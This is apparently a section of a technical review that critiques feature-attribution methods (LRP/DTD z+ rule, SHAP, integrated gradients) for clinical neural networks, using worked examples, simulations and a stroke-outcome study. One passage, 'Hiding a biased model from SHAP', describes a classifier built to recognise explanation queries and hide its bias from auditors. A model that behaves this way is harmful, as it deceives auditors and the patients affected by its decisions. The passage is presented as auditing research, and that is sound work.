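The first row follows the z+ root exactly and gives the right answer. The second is just as acceptable under the theory, although it credits everything to an input that has no effect. Nobody would choose it in practice, but Sixt and Landgraf conclude that "a theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient." A derivation from DTD does not support a rule if the same theory can also justify the opposite explanation.

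The third row shows what DTD software computes. In this network, DTD falsely credits x₂ only because it assumes that the factor linking a neuron's relevance to its activation is constant. The same assumption caused only a small error in the earlier two-layer example, so its effect can range from negligible to half of the output.

### Why later layers can stop mattering

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) raised a second criticism, showing that the z+ rule's scores can become almost independent of a network's later layers, which produce the final prediction.

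Each z+ step multiplies the relevance by a matrix of nonnegative shares. Suppose every layer has two neurons, A and B. A passes 70 percent of its relevance to the A below it and 30 percent to the B below it, while B passes 40 percent to A and 60 percent to B. The table shows how one unit of relevance is divided between A and B after several steps.

| Steps back | Starting from A | Starting from B | Difference |
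|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 | 0.008 |

After four steps, it hardly matters where the relevance started. Every step averages the columns of the one below, which makes them more alike. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices therefore converges to a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single column. The proof requires the sequence of matrices to approach a limit with no zero columns and no two columns at right angles. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Convolutional layers converge more slowly, because each neuron sees only part of the layer below.

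Once the product has converged, the later layers can change the overall size of the scores but not their proportions. The proportions still differ between patients because the shares depend on each patient's activations. The w² and zB rules also use only non-negative shares, so the result applies to DTD in general.

Sixt and colleagues confirmed the effect on 200 images per network. The z+ rule produced almost identical heatmaps for two different classes, "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", in the same photograph. They also replaced a network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and the heatmaps of the converging methods barely changed. In a third test, they passed two random sets of relevance down from an upper layer and measured the cosine similarity between them (1 means identical proportions). Every modified backward method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached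 at least 0.99. The popular setting α = 2, β = 1 converged too, even though it permits negative relevance.

DeepLIFT did not converge because its positive and negative relevance can influence each other as they are passed back toward the input. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. DeepSHAP uses DeepLIFT's rules, so it should also avoid convergence, and versions of SHAP that use only the model's outputs cannot have this problem. LRP-0 does not converge because it amounts to gradient × input.

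*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead attributes the insensitivity to an alignment between the input and the relevance that builds up from layer to layer. This account does not depend on non-negative matrices, and it also covers methods outside the rank-one theorem, such as guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes. Under this account, changing the weights does change a method's explanation if it destroys the alignment.

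### Shallow networks for patient tables

The rank-one theorem describes what happens as the number of layers grows, but a network for patient records may have only one or two hidden layers. The smallest network that Sixt and colleagues tested had four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and its z+ scores had already converged to a median cosine similarity above 0.999999, so the effect does not require dozens of layers. But a network with a single hidden layer has only one table of shares between the hidden neurons and the inputs, so there is no long product to converge.

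In the two-layer example, the z+ scores changed when the weight on h₂ went from −0.5 to +0.5, so the last layer does affect them. But if the weight goes from −0.5 to −0.9, the output falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and every score shrinks by the same factor. Age still gets two thirds of the total, severity one third and treatment nothing. A doctor who sees only these proportions cannot tell that the negative weight on h₂ has almost doubled in size. This insensitivity to the size of negative weights also occurs in shallow networks.

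The risk is greatest for networks with several outputs, such as one that predicts both death and readmission from shared hidden layers. If the z+ scores have converged, the explanations for death and readmission will have nearly the same proportions, whatever the model has learned about each outcome. An analyst can check this by replacing the last layer's weights with random ones and recomputing the scores. If the proportions stay the same, the scores do not explain that layer's contribution.

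### Different rules for different layers

Defenders of LRP responded mainly by restricting where the z+ rule applies. In a 2019 overview of LRP, Montavon, Binder and colleagues recommended combining LRP-0, the ε rule and the γ rule at different depths. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) used z+ or a similar rule for the convolutional layers of image networks and LRP-0 for the fully connected layers. With this combination, the heatmap changed when they explained a different class.

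Sixt and colleagues tested this combination and found that it only partly fixed the problem. In VGG-16, the fully connected layers could make whole areas of the heatmap brighter or darker but could not change the details within an area. In ResNet-50, the convergence remained. Sixt and Landgraf add that the reasons given for choosing a rule are vague. The 2019 overview advises users to ask people which kind of explanation they find most understandable, which is a different aim from describing the model correctly.

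The repair also does not extend to the fully connected networks used on tabular patient data. For these networks, Kohlbrenner and colleagues' recipe uses LRP-0 in every layer. The scores then depend on every layer and can be negative, but the method retains little of DTD.

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) gives some support for avoiding z+. It compared LRP rules on artificial graphs in which the researchers had planted the signal. On the structured patterns, the ε and γ rules gave the top score to a truly relevant node every time, while the αβ and z+ rules did so about 60 to 64 percent of the time. The models were equally accurate, so the difference came from the explanations. All the rules performed poorly on signals confined to a few isolated nodes.

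### A test with questions about pictures

Arras and colleagues (2022) replied by testing the existing z+ rule on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. Because the pictures were computer-generated, they knew which object each question concerned. The z+ heatmaps highlighted the right object particularly well. They suggested that the convergence might become a serious problem only in networks with very many layers.

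Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a similar network, which answered 93.47 percent of the questions correctly. They compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for an incorrect answer of the same kind and with heatmaps for a different question. Changing the answer made no visible difference to the heatmaps, although the highlighting moved to other objects when the question changed.

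They traced this to the network's design. The network combines the question with every pair of image locations early on, so locations that match the question have stronger activations, and the z+ rule follows those activations. The heatmap can therefore highlight the object the question asks about without reflecting how the network chose its answer. If someone retrained the last layers to output "sphere" instead of "cube", the heatmap would stay the same.

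Clinical validation often consists of checking that the top features make medical sense. Scores that follow large activations could pass this check by ranking well-known risk factors at the top, even if the scores did not depend on the layers that turn those factors into a prediction.

### What Shapley's axioms leave open

The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values is proven, so critics of SHAP question whether it applies to explaining predictions. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue that the marginal and conditional value functions both cause mathematical problems, and that fixing these problems requires further assumptions, including causal ones.

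A duplicated column illustrates the dilemma. Suppose a table records a laboratory value twice, in different units, so the two columns are identical after scaling. The table also records age, which is unrelated to the laboratory value. A linear model adds age to the first copy and ignores the second. For a patient whose three scaled values are all 1, with background averages of 0, marginal SHAP gives 1 to age, 1 to the first copy and 0 to the second. Conditional SHAP gives 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Under conditional SHAP, the redundant column halves the first copy's score, although the model gives that copy the same weight as age.

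The marginal version has the opposite weakness. Another model might compute age plus twice the first copy minus the second. It gives every real patient the same prediction as before, because the copies are always equal. But the marginal scores are 1, 2 and −1, so one laboratory value appears both to raise and to lower the risk. The scores differ only because the two models give different predictions for records in which the copies differ, which no real patient has.

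As described earlier, Janzing and colleagues reply that marginal scores correctly show what the program would do if someone changed one input and left the others alone. That holds here too, since changing only the second copy would lower the second model's output. A developer would want to know this, but a doctor cannot change one copy without the other.

### Hiding a biased model from SHAP

The reliance on unrealistic records also makes deception possible. Sixt and colleagues report that Slack and colleagues (2020) built a biased classifier that could keep both LIME and SHAP from revealing its bias. Broadly, such a model detects the unrealistic records used for an explanation and gives harmless outputs for those, while still making biased decisions about real people.

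This can work because Shapley's formula gives the same total weight to each possible number of features already present. With 11 features and a single reference record, that number ranges from 0 to 10. At 0, one of the two records compared is the complete reference, and at 10, one is the patient's complete record. At the other nine, both records mix values from the patient and the reference. Most of the weight in each score therefore falls on comparisons between artificial records, on which a dishonest developer can make the model do anything.

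The demonstration shows that an auditor cannot use SHAP scores to certify a model supplied by someone with a reason to hide its behavior. It does not suggest that ordinary clinical models are built to mislead. The conditional version of SHAP avoids unrealistic records in principle, but it has the drawbacks described earlier. An auditor can also work without attribution, by comparing the model's decisions for real patients who are alike except for the attribute in question.

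### Features that are irrelevant to a decision

Huang and Marques-Silva, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), compared SHAP with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if the patient's values for those features guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. They showed that, for some classifiers with yes/no features, SHAP gives non-zero scores to some irrelevant features and zero to some relevant ones.

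Two small rules reproduce both failures. For each rule, the background data contains every combination of yes and no feature values equally often, so the features are independent and the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP agree.

The first rule flags any patient who has had a stroke or is not taking a certain drug. If a patient has had a stroke and takes the drug, the stroke guarantees the flag, so the drug is irrelevant to this decision. But SHAP gives −1/8 to the drug and 3/8 to the stroke.

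The second rule flags a patient over 65 if test A is positive, and any other patient if test B is positive. A patient over 65 with two positive results is therefore flagged. Age is relevant because being over 65 and having a positive test A is enough to guarantee the flag. For this patient, SHAP gives 3/8 to test A, 1/8 to test B and 0 to age. Age gets 0 because knowing it makes a flag more likely when only test A's result is known, and less likely by the same amount when only test B's result is known.

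SHAP's defenders can fairly answer that it was not designed to find sufficient sets. The drug gets a score of −1/8 because taking it lowers the chance of a flag for people without a previous stroke. Still, a doctor who asks why this patient was flagged could easily read the score as part of the answer.

Marques-Silva and colleagues later traced the fault to the value function, not Shapley's formula. One correction sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the decision and to 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature then never changes v and always gets a score of zero. The first rule's scores become 1 for the previous stroke and 0 for the drug, while the second rule's become 2/3 for test A and 1/6 each for age and test B. However, these scores require a yes/no decision, such as whether the risk exceeds a threshold, and they can never be negative, so they cannot show that a treatment lowered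 the predicted risk. Computing them also means checking every possible record, which is hard for a large network.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from SHAP and many similar methods can be no better than random guessing for predicting how a model would respond to a change in one feature.

The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness here means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the background. The linearity condition is weaker than Shapley's axiom because it covers only models that add up a separate curve for each feature. In such a model, each feature must get the score it would get if its own curve were the whole model.

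Together they mean that the scores can carry little information about slopes. In a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, a feature's score must equal the height of its curve at the patient's value minus the curve's average height over the background. The curve can rise, fall or stay flat near the patient's value without changing that difference. An example uses three models of scaled age, a patient with a value of 2 and a reference of 0.

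| Model | SHAP score for age | Output if age rises slightly |
|---|---|---|
| age | 2 | rises |
| the smaller of 2 × age and 2 | 2 | stays the same |
| the smaller of 3 × age and 4 − age | 2 | falls |

A score of zero is no more informative. The smaller of 3 × age and 6 − 3 × age is zero when age is 0 and when age is 2, so age gets a score of zero, although the output is falling steeply at 2. Shapley values close to zero don't, in general, show that a feature has no effect, but Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that used such values to conclude that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

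The proof also requires that the feature can vary continuously around the patient's value and that the background includes values outside the range of changes in question. The class of possible models must include many piecewise linear functions, a condition that ReLU networks of reasonable size meet. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values. It therefore covers the standardized measurements in the table, but not a yes/no column such as treatment.

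"No better than random guessing" refers to the worst case. A rule that uses the scores to decide whether the output is rising or falling is judged on the least favourable model of each type. Someone who ignores the scores and says "rising" 70 percent of the time is right for 70 percent of rising cases and 30 percent of falling ones, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better combination. But in a linear model, the scores identify the slopes, provided the patient and the reference differ. Trained clinical networks may lie in between. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in a calculation for simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets, including tabular ones.

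The theorem limits what users can infer from complete and linear attributions, but it does not prove that two methods producing such attributions must disagree. Sarpong and Commey describe it more broadly, as showing that no attribution can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. To learn how the prediction depends on age, a user can run the patient's record through the network with many different ages and compare the outputs. The number of runs grows quickly when many features are varied in combination, so the user has to decide first which changes matter.

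### Whether DTD falls under the theorem

DTD meets neither condition in general. Because its scores add up to the whole output, they are complete in the theorem's sense only when the average output over the background is zero. DTD also fails linearity, as the linear score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ from the previous section shows. For the patient (2, 1, 1), both rules would give age a score of 2 if the age term were the whole model, but in the full model the z+ rule gives it 2/3 and the w² rule gives it 1/6.

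The theorem does not cover DTD, but that does not make DTD's scores more informative about slopes. When a model has only one input and the biases receive no relevance, conservation requires that input's score to equal the whole output. In the table above, the first and third models both have an output of 2, and the z+ rule gives age a score of 2 in each. (The third model can be written as a ReLU network with output 3h₁ − 4h₂, where h₁ = max(0, age) and h₂ = max(0, age − 1), so its biases meet DTD's conditions.) Again, the score is the same even though the output is rising in one model and falling in the other.

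LRP-0 does distinguish them. It gives age a score of 2 in the first model and −2 in the third, where it assigns the remaining 4 to the bias of h₂. The negative score correctly shows that the output falls as age rises, and it is possible because the feature scores no longer have to add up to the output.

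## Simulations in which the right answer is known

In a simulation, researchers write a formula, use it to generate artificial records and outcomes, train a network on them and check the attributions against the contributions in the formula. Hospital records don't allow this check because they show a patient's age and outcome but not how much age contributed to a network's prediction. Comparing two methods on such records, as Krishna and colleagues did, can show that they disagree but not which one is closer to the truth. Two methods can also agree because they share the same error.

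This check works only if the network has learned the formula. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, points out that an imperfectly trained network may not have learned it, since many models can fit the same data about equally well. It therefore uses networks built by hand, whose behavior is known. *How do features act in an individual prediction* (2026) instead runs every test twice, first on the formula itself and then on models trained on noisy data from it, including a neural network. Errors in the first run must come from the explanation method, while any further errors in the second run may come from training.

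### Koenen and Wright's comparison

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) compared methods from both families on simulated tabular datasets. The outcome in each dataset was a sum of separate effects, one per feature. These included linear effects, piecewise effects, jumps at a threshold, and effects of categorical features. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on the data, then correlated each method's scores with the true effects on 1,000 test rows.

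A correlation does not change if every score for a feature goes up by the same amount or is multiplied by the same positive number, so methods that divide up different totals can be compared fairly. A method does badly only if its scores fail to rise and fall with the true effect from one patient to the next.

One set of simulations compared preprocessing methods, three for scaling the continuous columns and four for encoding the categories. It used 12 features and 200 repetitions. Another varied the strength of the effects, with weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The last tested whether the scores could be used to separate relevant from irrelevant features. It used 500 repetitions and 20 features, half of which had no effect.

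The Shapley-based methods tracked the true effects best. Most of the other methods agreed with one another once the inputs were centred so that each column had a mean of zero. The exception was LRP with the αβ rule, a family of rules that includes DTD's z+ rule. It did moderately well on linear effects, but was close to guessing on non-linear effects and on dummy-coded categories, where every category except one has its own column of zeros and ones.

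A poor correlation for a weak effect may come from the network rather than the attribution method. If two features have the same distribution and the same shape of effect, one with a weight of 0.1 accounts for only a hundredth as much variation in the outcome as one with a weight of 1. A network can ignore the weaker feature and lose almost no accuracy. An accurate attribution would give that feature scores near zero, and they would correlate poorly with the formula. This affects every method that explains the same network, so it cannot account for the gap between SHAP and LRP.

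Detecting relevant features also differs from measuring their effects. In a linear model with standardized inputs, a highly relevant feature has a SHAP score of zero for any patient whose value is exactly average. Ranking one patient's features by score can therefore put a relevant feature below an irrelevant one that gained a small weight in training. Koenen and Wright used this simulation to investigate why evaluation measures based on rankings give inconsistent results.

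### Whether they tested DTD

The αβ rule is the same as DTD's z+ rule only when α = 1, β = 0 and the inputs are not negative. Koenen and Wright do not state which values of α and β they used. They ran the methods with the R package innsight. *From Deep Neural Network Predictions Toward Understanding* (Koenen, 2025) presents both the package and the simulation study. In the package's source code, *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)*, α is 0.5 by default.

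With α = 0.5, the inputs that raise a neuron's sum share half of its relevance, so the scores can add up to the output only if the inputs that lower the sum share the other half. For the invented patient (2, 1, 1) and the network max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃), age would then get 1/3, severity 1/6 and treatment +1/2. Treatment would have the largest positive score although it lowers the output. However, Koenen and Wright may not have used this default, because they describe the weighting of positive and negative contributions as uneven.

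Even α = 1 would be a poor test of DTD as its theory prescribes. Centred columns contain negative values, as do the standardized inputs in the stroke study that used both methods, so DTD requires the w² or zB rule at the input layer. For fully connected layers, innsight offers only LRP-0, the ε rule and the αβ rule. The simulations therefore test a method closely related to DTD and do not test the w² rule.

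### Why the αβ rule does badly

Hand calculations show that α = 1 is enough to produce the same pattern. One example uses the linear score age + severity − 2 × treatment and three patients who all have a scaled age of 2. The age and severity columns have means of zero.

| Severity, treatment | Score | True effect of age | SHAP score for age | αβ score for age (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
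| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| −1, 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

Age has the same effect each time, but its αβ score depends on the patient's other features because the rule shrinks the positive contributions until they add up to the output. In the last row, the output is negative, so the score for age is also negative. DTD's theory excludes negative outputs, but raw risk scores are often negative. Age still influences its own αβ score, so some correlation remains, which fits the moderate results for linear effects.

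Non-linear effects can remove the correlation altogether. Suppose the effect of age is the smaller of 3 × age and 4 − age, a curve from the previous section. A network can compute this as 3 max(0, age) − 4 max(0, age − 1). Let the output be this effect plus severity, and consider patients with a scaled severity of 3.

| Scaled age | True effect of age | Output | z+ score for age |
|---|---|---|---|
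| 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 10/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The correlation between the true effects and the z+ scores is exactly zero. This network meets all of DTD's conditions on inputs, biases and outputs, so misuse cannot explain the failure. The z+ rule discards the second term because its weight is negative, but that term makes the curve turn downwards. With a reference age of zero, the SHAP scores would be 3, 2 and 1.

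### Scaling and encoding

Suppose a linear model adds 0.1 to the raw score for each year of age. The patients range from 20 to 100 years old, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. For a 60-year-old, gradient × input gives age a score of 6 if age is in years, 4 if it is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and 1 if it is standardized. The model makes the same predictions in each case. The SHAP score is always 1, because it measures the difference from the average patient. The two methods agree when age is standardized because an input of zero then represents the average age.

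This explains why centring made most methods in the simulations give similar results. It also means that a comparison on uncentred data partly measures how the data were coded. Gradient × input could rank a patient's age first or last depending on the units, even though in a linear model its attributions for age would correlate perfectly with age's true effect whatever the units.

Encoding causes a different problem. Suppose a symptom has types A, B and C, with true effects of −1, 0 and 1 on a linear score. Dummy coding leaves one type without a column. If the analyst omits B, the columns for A and C have weights of −1 and 1. LRP-0 then correctly gives −1, 0 and 1 to patients with types A, B and C. The z+ rule gives zero for both A and B, so a protective type looks the same as a neutral one. If the analyst omits C instead, the remaining weights are both negative, so the z+ rule gives the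 symptom zero for every patient. LRP-0 gives −2, −1 and 0, which still correlates perfectly with the true effects.

The z+ results therefore depend on an encoding choice that analysts often leave to their software. SHAP has encoding problems too, since it can mix columns from different records and create a patient with two types of the same symptom. In a linear model this does not distort the total for the symptom, but a trained network may respond to such a record unpredictably. In their Alzheimer's study, Pölsterl and colleagues replace an absent clinical value with zero, and they note that this removes its influence only if zero does not already stand for a real category.

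### Do different references explain the disagreement?

Koenen and Wright argue that methods disagree mostly because they compare a prediction with different references. Their results for centred inputs support this for most of the methods they tested. Gradient × input and LRP-0 implicitly use zero as the reference. When inputs are centred, zero is also the average, and these two methods disagree much less with methods that use an average reference.

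A different fixed reference alone does not explain why the αβ rule tracked the true effects less well than SHAP. When effects simply add up, changing SHAP's reference shifts a feature's score by the same amount for every patient, so the score's correlation with the true effect stays the same.

The αβ rule can be described as using a reference that changes from patient to patient. In the table of three patients aged 2, its scores for age match comparisons with ages of 0, 4/3 and 3. This description is accurate, but it only restates the rule's behavior. The reference depends on how the rule treats positive and negative contributions, and neither centring the data nor giving SHAP a different background sample can correct that treatment. For these methods, the reference accounts for part of the disagreement, but probably not the largest part.

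### What additive data can establish

Koenen and Wright acknowledge that their data had no correlated features and no interactions. This limits how much credit SHAP deserves, because the formulas were additive and the true effects were therefore the same as the formulas' Shapley values, apart from a constant. SHAP could go wrong only if the network had learned the formula badly or the calculation was inexact.

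The test is still useful because a method that cannot recover separate effects when the data contain no other kind is hard to trust on a table of patient data. The αβ rule often failed to recover them. SHAP succeeded, but this does not show that it divides joint effects correctly, because the simulated data contained no joint effects. The features were also independent, so the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP had the same target.

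### Adding interactions

*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) compares two methods that are often treated as interchangeable. Baseline Shapley is SHAP with a single reference, and integrated gradients is the single-reference form of expected gradients.

Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients provably give identical scores for additive formulas with differentiable effects, for products of different features such as x₁x₂, and for sums of these. The scores differ for x₁x₂². With a reference of zero, baseline Shapley divides this term equally between the two features, while integrated gradients gives one third to x₁ and two thirds to x₂.

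Feng and colleagues then trained ReLU networks on 10,000 artificial records and explained 100 randomly drawn ones, using the middle of each feature's range as the reference. The first formula was additive, with five features, so any difference between the methods had to come from the trained network. The differences were small. The second formula had eight features and several kinds of interaction:

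x₁ + x₂ + … + x₈ + x₁x₂ + 0.5x₃x₄² + 2 max(x₅, x₆) + 1.5|x₇ + x₈|

The methods differed more here, but their disagreement was not much larger for the trained network than for the formula itself. Most of it therefore came from the shape of the interactions rather than from training. Feng and colleagues judged the differences "not excessively big" and suggested choosing whichever method is more convenient.

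The evidence for this is a set of histograms, and the spread over 100 records can be acceptable even if there is serious disagreement on individual records. The following scores for x₅ and x₆ are calculated from the formula, with a reference value of 0.5.

| x₅, x₆ | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9, 1.8 | 4.2, 1.3 | 2.9, 2.6 |
| 1.9, 2.0 | 1.4, 4.5 | 2.8, 3.1 |

A small change in x₆ cuts the integrated-gradients score for x₅ by two thirds but barely changes its Shapley score. If x₅ and x₆ were two laboratory values and the risk depended on the worse one, integrated gradients would give two nearly identical patients different main reasons for their risk. Some software offers expected gradients as a version of SHAP, so a clinical paper that reports "SHAP" for a neural network may contain either Shapley scores or expected gradients.

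*AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested SHAP on ReLU networks trained on linear and interaction data. SHAP matched the study's stated answers less well on the interaction data, partly because of how the study defined those answers. For non-linear formulas, it defined the right answer as the slope of the true function times the input. For a curve such as x₁², this differs from the Shapley value, as shown earlier, so even a perfectly computed SHAP value would be marked wrong, and gradient-based methods have an advantage. The networks also classified only about 84 percent of test records correctly on the interaction data, compared with 92 percent on the linear data. The study scored only the correctly classified records, but a network can classify a record correctly without having learned the right formula.

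There may be no neutral way to choose the right answer when features interact. The invented patient's score for age can be 4/3, 2 or 2/3, depending on how one divides the joint effects, even though the formula is fully known. A simulation can test whether a method follows a chosen rule for dividing them, but researchers must justify the rule separately.

### Measuring the error of an approximation

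Simulation avoids this difficulty when the goal is only to measure how close a fast method comes to the exact Shapley values. Pölsterl and colleagues used the test on 16-point shapes described earlier to measure this for SVEHNN, their approximation for networks that combine brain shape with clinical variables.

With the same number of network evaluations, SVEHNN ranked the points more accurately than random sampling, but its estimates of the size of the scores had a higher mean squared error (0.044, against 0.034 for sampling). Pölsterl and colleagues attribute the higher error to the normal distributions that SVEHNN uses to approximate activations inside the network. This kind of error would not show up in a study that reports only rankings.

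Occlusion, which removes one point at a time, needed only 17 evaluations. Its mean squared error was 16.1, and its rank correlation with the exact values was 0.32. Occlusion equals the Shapley value when effects are additive, so an error that large means the points interacted strongly. Removing features one at a time from a patient's record could mislead in the same way.

The test does not cover the clinical columns, which enter SVEHNN's network at a final linear layer. Each contribution there is a weight times a value, so it needs no approximation. Pölsterl and colleagues also could not repeat the test on their real patients, because each scan had 1,024 points, too many to compute exact Shapley values. For a small patient table with 11 features, an analyst can compute the exact values for the trained network and measure the error of a faster method directly.

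### Adding correlation

Clinical features are usually correlated, and correlation can change which answer a simulation should count as right. *InstaSHAP* (2025) illustrates this with the formula x + xy. As the correlation between x and y increases, each feature can account for more of the outcome alone, leaving less for their interaction. Once the correlation reaches about one half, the part left for the interaction is no longer positively correlated with the outcome, even though the formula still contains xy.

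The Shapley values for a single patient show how this affects an attribution. Suppose x and y are standardized and jointly normal, and both equal 1 for the patient.

| Correlation | Marginal SHAP for x, y | Conditional SHAP for x, y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.25, 0.25 | 1, 0.5 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The formula and the patient stay the same throughout, but when the features are identical, the marginal version assigns y zero and the conditional version assigns it half of the total. Sarpong and Commey consider this choice unusually important for tabular data because the two versions can contradict each other. For tree models, they recommend reporting the marginal version by default and discussing the conditional one when the correlation is structural, such as when one column is calculated from another.

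Newer simulations have begun to separate the effects of correlation and interaction. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) first strengthens the interactions between independent features, which lowers the additive share of the signal from 100 percent to about 26 percent. It then fixes the interaction weight and raises the correlation from 0.30 to 0.60 and 0.85. *How do features act in an individual prediction* links two of its eight features with a correlation parameter of 0.8. Designs like these would be a harder test for SHAP than Koenen and Wright's.

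Correlated columns would also be a harder test for DTD, but for a different reason. DTD uses no background sample, so correlation in the data affects its scores only through training. When two columns carry nearly the same information, the network can put its weight on either, spread it over both, or even give them large weights of opposite sign that mostly cancel out. The z+ rule ignores the negative weight in such a pair, so DTD's scores could differ greatly between networks whose predictions for real patients are almost identical.

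## The stroke study that used both methods

In *Opening the black box of artificial intelligence for clinical decision support*, Zihni, Madai and colleagues (2020) used both DTD and SHAP to explain predictions for stroke patients. They applied DTD to a neural network and SHAP to a set of decision trees, then compared the feature rankings with each other and with the coefficients of three simpler models. Both methods ranked age and stroke severity highest but ranked diabetes differently. Because each method explained a different model, this difference could come from either the methods or the models.

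### Patients, models and accuracy

The patients had taken part in 1000plus, a study of acute ischemic stroke (stroke caused by a blocked artery) at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Of the 514 patients with scans from three time points, 104 had no recorded outcome. Zihni and colleagues excluded another 96, nearly all because of the stroke's location or because the scan showed no damage, which left 314.

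Each model received seven features: age, sex, stroke severity, history of heart disease, diabetes, high cholesterol, and whether the patient had received thrombolysis, a drug treatment that dissolves clots. Most of the strokes were mild, with a median severity of 3 on the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale, which runs from 0 to 42.

The models predicted how disabled each patient would be three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). A score of 3 or more, meaning the patient needed help or had died, counted as a bad outcome. There were 88 bad outcomes and 226 good ones.

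Three of the five models were logistic regressions, which multiply each feature by a coefficient, add up the products and convert the sum into a probability. One was plain logistic regression, and the other two, the lasso and the elastic net, also penalize large coefficients. The fourth model, CatBoost, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors made by the earlier ones. The fifth was a neural network with one hidden layer of 5 to 20 ReLU neurons.

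Zihni and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 50 times. Each time, they randomly assigned four fifths of the patients to training and the rest to testing, then dropped enough good-outcome patients from the training set to make the two outcomes equally common. That left about 140 patients for training. Each test set had about 63 patients, about 18 of whom had a bad outcome.

They measured performance with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient with a bad outcome than for one with a good outcome. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The median test AUC was 0.83 for the network, the plain logistic regression and the lasso, and 0.81 for the elastic net and the trees. The trees also had the largest gap between training and test performance, which suggests they had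 partly learned patterns specific to their training patients.

Zihni and colleagues considered the models' similar performance an advantage. If one model had been much more accurate, a more plausible feature ranking from it might have been due to its accuracy rather than the explanation method. But models with similar AUCs can still rely on different features, because the AUC depends only on how a model orders the patients.

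### The rankings

| Model | Explained with | Age and severity | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regressions | coefficients | top two, except in the plain version | sex and diabetes high |
| Boosted trees | SHAP | clearly the top two | thrombolysis slightly above the rest |
| Neural network | DTD | top two | diabetes about level with age |

Earlier research had already established age and severity as the strongest predictors of stroke outcome, so Zihni and colleagues expected them to come first. They expected less from thrombolysis because most strokes were mild and few patients had received it. (They put the treated share at about 31 percent, but their own table gives 74 of 314, or 24 percent. The higher figure is the ratio of treated to untreated patients.)

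The researchers concluded that newer models can be explained in ways that fit medical knowledge and resemble traditional rankings. They found the trees' ranking the most clinically reliable and complete. They had not expected diabetes to score about as high as age, and they could not explain why the rankings differed on diabetes and sex. They therefore called for further validation, on other datasets and with other explanation methods for networks, before anyone accepts such rankings without question.

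All the published rankings are global, so they do not show how often DTD and SHAP would have given different main reasons for the same patient's prediction.

### Method and model changed together

Zihni and colleagues used three of the possible combinations of model and explanation method. DTD needs neurons, so it does not apply directly to trees, but the researchers could have used the other combinations they left out.

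| Model | Coefficients | SHAP | DTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | used | possible | possible |
| Boosted trees | not applicable | used | not applicable |
| Neural network | not applicable | possible | used |

The network may have relied on diabetes more than the trees did, or DTD may have exaggerated its role. Diabetes also ranked highly by coefficient in the logistic regressions, which did not involve DTD, so the models themselves may have differed.

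Coefficients can also distort comparisons between features, because each one measures how much the raw score changes when its feature rises by one unit. Zihni and colleagues standardized their features but do not say whether this included the yes/no columns. If those columns stayed as zeros and ones, one unit of diabetes is the step from no to yes, or about 2.3 standard deviations, while one unit of age is one standard deviation. The coefficient for diabetes would then be about 2.3 times as large as on the standardized scale, and the one for sex about twice as large. SHAP scores for the same logistic regression would not depend on whether the yes/no columns were standardized.

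Sex ranked high in the logistic regressions but not in the network or the trees. The z+ rule could have lowered its rank in the network if the weights on sex were mostly negative, but that would not explain its low rank in the trees.

The agreement on age and severity is also hard to credit to the methods, because even a crude measure of importance will probably rank two features first when they predict the outcome much better than the others. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since two random rankings of seven features share the same top two only once in 21 times.

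Low correlation between the features also made agreement easier, because a model is less able to use one feature in place of another when they are nearly independent. Zihni and colleagues measured the correlation with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one feature's variance that the other six explain. The values ranged from 1.15 to 1.91, a level of correlation they considered negligible.

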